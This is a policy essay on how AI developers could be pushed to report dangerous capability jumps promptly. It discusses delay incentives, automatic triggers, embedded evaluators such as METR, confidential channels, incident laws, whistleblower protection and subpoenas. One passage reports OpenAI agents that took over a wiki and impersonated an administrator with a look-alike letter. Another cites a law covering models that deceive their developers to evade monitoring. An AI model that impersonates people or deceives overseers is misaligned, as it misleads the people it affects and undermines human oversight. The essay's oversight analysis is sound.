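Other emergencies have developed faster than the people meeting about them could respond. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden before the Politburo's special group first met. In September 2008, bankers and officials had a single weekend to save Lehman and failed.

With AI, the danger may change in kind while people talk. Ebola spread during the 65 days between Manga's email and the declaration, but doctors fought it in August much as they would have in June. If AI research were moving at twice its earlier pace, 65 days would bring more than four months of progress at the old rate, and delegates might spend the time agreeing on rules for a model that its developer had already replaced. Unlike the spread of a virus, though, the pace of AI progress is partly a choice, because companies can order training runs stopped while the delegates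 meet.

It would also be hard to say when an AI emergency had ended. WHO declared an Ebola outbreak over in a country after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the virus's longest usual incubation period. But an AI capability doesn't disappear when people stop using it. Someone may have copied the model, and other developers may be close to building their own.

Open-ended emergencies are common in law. President Carter declared one in November 1979 over the American hostages in Iran, and his successors renewed it for more than 40 years after the hostages came home. That emergency mostly restricted dealings with a foreign government, so few Americans had reason to demand its end. An AI emergency could restrict some of the country's most valuable companies for as long as it lasted.

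The uncertainty gives a developer another reason to wait. In the first invented example, early action brought the developer 10 if the danger was real. Suppose it also loses 1 for every month that restrictions last. If it expects them to last three months, it declares an emergency once it thinks the danger is more than 30% likely to be real. If it expects them to last a year, it expects to lose 12, so it won't declare one even if it is certain the danger is real.

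## What would make waiting less attractive?

A law could ease the fear of an endless emergency by setting an end date in advance. If a developer lost 1 for each month of restrictions, as in the last example, and the law limited them to one month, the developer would declare at a probability of 10% instead of 30%. Most other proposals either make staying silent worse for the developer or give the decision to someone who loses nothing by declaring.

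### Triggers judged by outsiders

Governments and companies can agree on a trigger, a measurable condition that sets off a fixed response, before anyone knows who will meet it. US stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, as happened on four days in March 2020. Because the halt is automatic, nobody has to declare a crash and risk being blamed for causing it.

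A trigger of this kind would help a minister who has promised growth, or an executive who fears raising a false alarm, because either could say the rule left them no choice. But it would not reduce what a company loses to rivals once the response begins. The company would also still produce most of the measurements, even if an outside panel such as MacAskill's judged them.

The condition is hard to write. METR put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That result would have triggered a rule requiring only that the interval include 2, but not one requiring a best estimate of 2. METR's other analyses varied so widely that either side could have found one that supported its position. The parties would have to agree beforehand on the data, the baseline, the method and how much uncertainty to accept.

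Rigid conditions can also miss a real emergency. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money for poor countries if an epidemic met certain conditions. Ebola then killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the bonds paid nothing because the conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country. A panel that can use its judgment avoids this problem, though companies and governments can lobby it.

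Developers might game a trigger by choosing which models to test, or by crediting less of their progress to AI. Evaluators can make this harder by running the tests themselves and keeping some of them secret. Stopping a developer from rushing is more difficult. China introduced automatic halts in stock trading in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days, because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. A developer that saw a pause coming might likewise hurry to finish a training run.

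False alarms do less damage if the first response is small. An unnecessary 15-minute trading halt harms hardly anyone, so exchanges can use a sensitive trigger. An AI emergency plan could likewise have two triggers, the first requiring only a report and a meeting, and the second requiring a pause. But a fast-moving danger might not leave time for the second.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside panel needs data it can trust, and embedded evaluators could supply it. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see that material and publish their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR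 staff got office space, company hardware and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The terms of METR's November review were better than the previous ones. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a section of the August risk report, they worked from that report alone, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers about any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

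OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable.

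Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This restriction could matter a lot in an emergency, because staff may notice that a model has become much more capable before any benchmark shows it. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

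Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to believe one thing in private and publish another. They do little to reduce what the company loses by declaring an emergency, and they can't order it to do anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that auditors with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

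METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority. The objection about staffing also seems right. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organizations "feel woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough. If each of five developers wanted a team of six, evaluators would need 30 people who understand frontier models and have turned down developers' salaries.

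### Publishing the evidence

METR also wants the public to be better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and its website lists a proposal for this. In 2025, METR advised the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research, and suggested preparing rules that would require companies to report training runs above a certain scale. An official measurement of research automation would let outsiders check a company's claims about its own pace.

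METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in September, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. She wants evaluators to investigate the risks as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they find legally and socially awkward to share in private. Scientists who gain little from faster AI could join the debate, and anyone could check whether an evaluator had been too friendly to a company. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff will prevent full openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

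If evidence were published, people who ignored a danger would have less reason to hope that nobody would ever find out. But publishing it would also increase the fear of helping rivals, especially when the evidence explains why a company's research has sped up.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted text, for the commercial reason it had already given. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that even if there is a case for not publishing material, it can still be shown to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

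Byrne's argument is stronger in principle, because MPs don't compete with Anthropic. But Anthropic's lawyers may remember that in 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them.

### Telling the government in confidence

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a more regular confidential route in 2024. A coordinator inside the US government would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and independent researchers. The coordinator would pass serious reports to agencies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public found out. In one example, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at hacking, and officials use the model to help protect critical infrastructure.

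Reporting an emergency confidentially to officials weakens the fear of rivals, and in Ding's model a confidential channel greatly reduced pursuit. It also avoids a fall in the share price. It does not help much if the officials have their own reasons to wait.

The proposal built on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists as defunct. Current federal arrangements are voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House finished a wider framework by 1 August. According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), it includes promises of confidentiality and a classified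 threshold, as well as the 30-day window for testing before release.

The government did not publish the framework (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Semafor had pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without having read the framework. A classified threshold is harder to game, but the public can't tell when a model has crossed it or whether officials responded. The window also depends on a public release, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may never enter it.

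Critics worry about leaks, because a government office that collects reports of dangerous capabilities would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Officials can limit the damage by asking only what a model can do and who needs to prepare, and having evaluators inspect the technical details at the company. That works for most hacking or biological dangers, though a spy who obtained even a short report would learn which company to target.

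Voluntary reporting also lets companies wait. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. On 26 May they began impersonating one of its administrators, using a Cyrillic letter to imitate the person's username. The public learned of this only in early September. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months.

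### Incident laws in California, New York and Europe

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, the weakness that Gomez and colleagues identified. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm has resulted, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

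New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Later amendments bring most of its definitions close to those in California's law.

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

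Only the EU's fines are large enough to weigh against the commercial reasons for staying silent. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue at that rate.

None of the three laws treats a doubling of research speed as an incident, but another provision of SB 53 might reveal such a doubling. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can keep these summaries confidential.

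European law also requires some reports before any harm has occurred. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training compute. Legislators could write a similar rule for research speed, although speed is much harder to measure than compute.

### From day 0 to day 90

Suppose that on day 0 a lab sees its research speed reach twice the old pace, passing the threshold in its safety policy. By day 15 it has made as much progress as it used to make in a month, and by day 90 as much as it used to make in six months.

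| Arrangement | Who knows by day 15 | Who must act by day 15 | Who knows by day 90 | Who must act by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Some staff and executives, and any officials they choose to tell | Nobody, until the lab formally decides it has crossed | The same people, unless the lab announces it | The lab, if it has made that decision |
| Mandatory reporting under present laws | Some staff and executives | Nobody | Perhaps California officials, through a quarterly summary | The lab must send the summary, but officials need not respond |
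| Mandatory reporting of crossed thresholds | Staff, executives and officials | The lab, which must report | Also any defenders whom officials have warned | Whoever the law names |
| Embedded evaluation | Staff, executives and probably the evaluators | Nobody | The public, if the evaluators have published | The lab, under its own policy |

Under voluntary reporting, day 90 may pass in silence. Anthropic acknowledged its own threshold 118 days after the cut-off date of its August report.

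Present laws do little to make waiting less attractive. California's 15-day reporting deadline does not apply, because faster research is not an incident. The quarterly summary should arrive by about day 90, but a lab that considers the risk low could say so without mentioning how fast its research is moving.

The third arrangement, which no law yet requires, gives officials 75 days to check the finding and prepare before day 90. But the clock would start when the lab discovered that it had crossed the threshold, so a lab with an estimate of 1.97 could avoid starting it by saying it had not discovered a crossing.

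Embedded evaluators might see the data within days, but evaluating it carefully takes longer. According to the dates in Bot Mutiny's account, METR spent 78 days at Anthropic and published a week later. An evaluation that began on day 0 and took as long would become public on day 85, and even then nobody outside the lab would have to act on it.

A law could combine the two by starting the clock when either the lab or its evaluators conclude that a crossing is plausible. The lab could then no longer gain time by keeping its own estimate just below the line. Officials would hear by day 15 at the latest if the evaluators reached that conclusion at once, or a few weeks later if they needed more data. The law would also have to require officials to make a public decision by a set date, or the delay would move from the lab to the government.

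### Employees who report

Under any of these arrangements, an employee can still report a danger that the company has not disclosed. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection against punishment covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices that research has doubled in speed may not qualify.

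EU protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act took effect in August 2026. Anthropic's employees gained another safeguard when the company listed its shares, because US law protects staff of public companies who report suspected securities fraud. If the company misled investors about a dangerous model, an employee could report that even though no federal law covers the danger itself.

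Legal protection for employees can lead to some reports that secrecy would otherwise prevent. If 50 people know about a danger and protection raises each one's chance of reporting it from 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one reports it rises from 39% to 78%. Employees protected from dismissal may still stay quiet out of loyalty to colleagues or to preserve the value of their shares.

Companies have used the threat of losing those shares to keep employees quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they didn't agree never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. Banning such agreements would cost little and reveal nothing to rivals, because employees could take their concerns to officials instead of the press.

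### Subpoenas

Piper has also proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could use a subpoena to demand the evidence that the company removed from METR's report. Democrats will control the committees of both chambers from January, so the proposal no longer depends on Republicans who support the president.

A subpoena makes concealment more likely to fail, and it applies even to people who never agreed to cooperate. It works best when someone already knows what to ask for. METR's redaction notices help because they show a committee roughly what kinds of evidence are missing.

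Enforcing a subpoena can be slow. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, defied a House subpoena in 2021 and did not go to prison for it until July 2024. A listed company would probably comply much sooner, to avoid alarming its investors. Tobacco companies fought a House subpoena in 1998 but handed over about 39,000 internal documents within months. The committee then published them online, which served the public well but would worry any AI company with secrets to protect. To get evidence about AI quickly, a committee could promise to read the most sensitive parts in a closed session, with METR's staff there to explain them.

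### Commitments between countries

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

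Shared alerts could leave a company less isolated when it declares an emergency, since a company that warns others can expect warnings in return. But the signatories decide for themselves what is serious and when to speak, so they still have almost as much reason to delay.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border and harm them. The convention did not end concealment. In 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible. European governments knew about the cloud from their own instruments, but they would have no such instruments to detect a secret AI model.

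A duty to report would not require a developer to stop any research, because it can tell its own government about a danger in 15 days while the work continues. This makes the duty much less open than a long pause by one country to the objection that AI rules would bind only countries that obey the law. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The most capable models are mostly American, so a US law would cover the companies likely to meet a new danger first, whatever China did. European law reaches further, since it applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, including a Chinese one.
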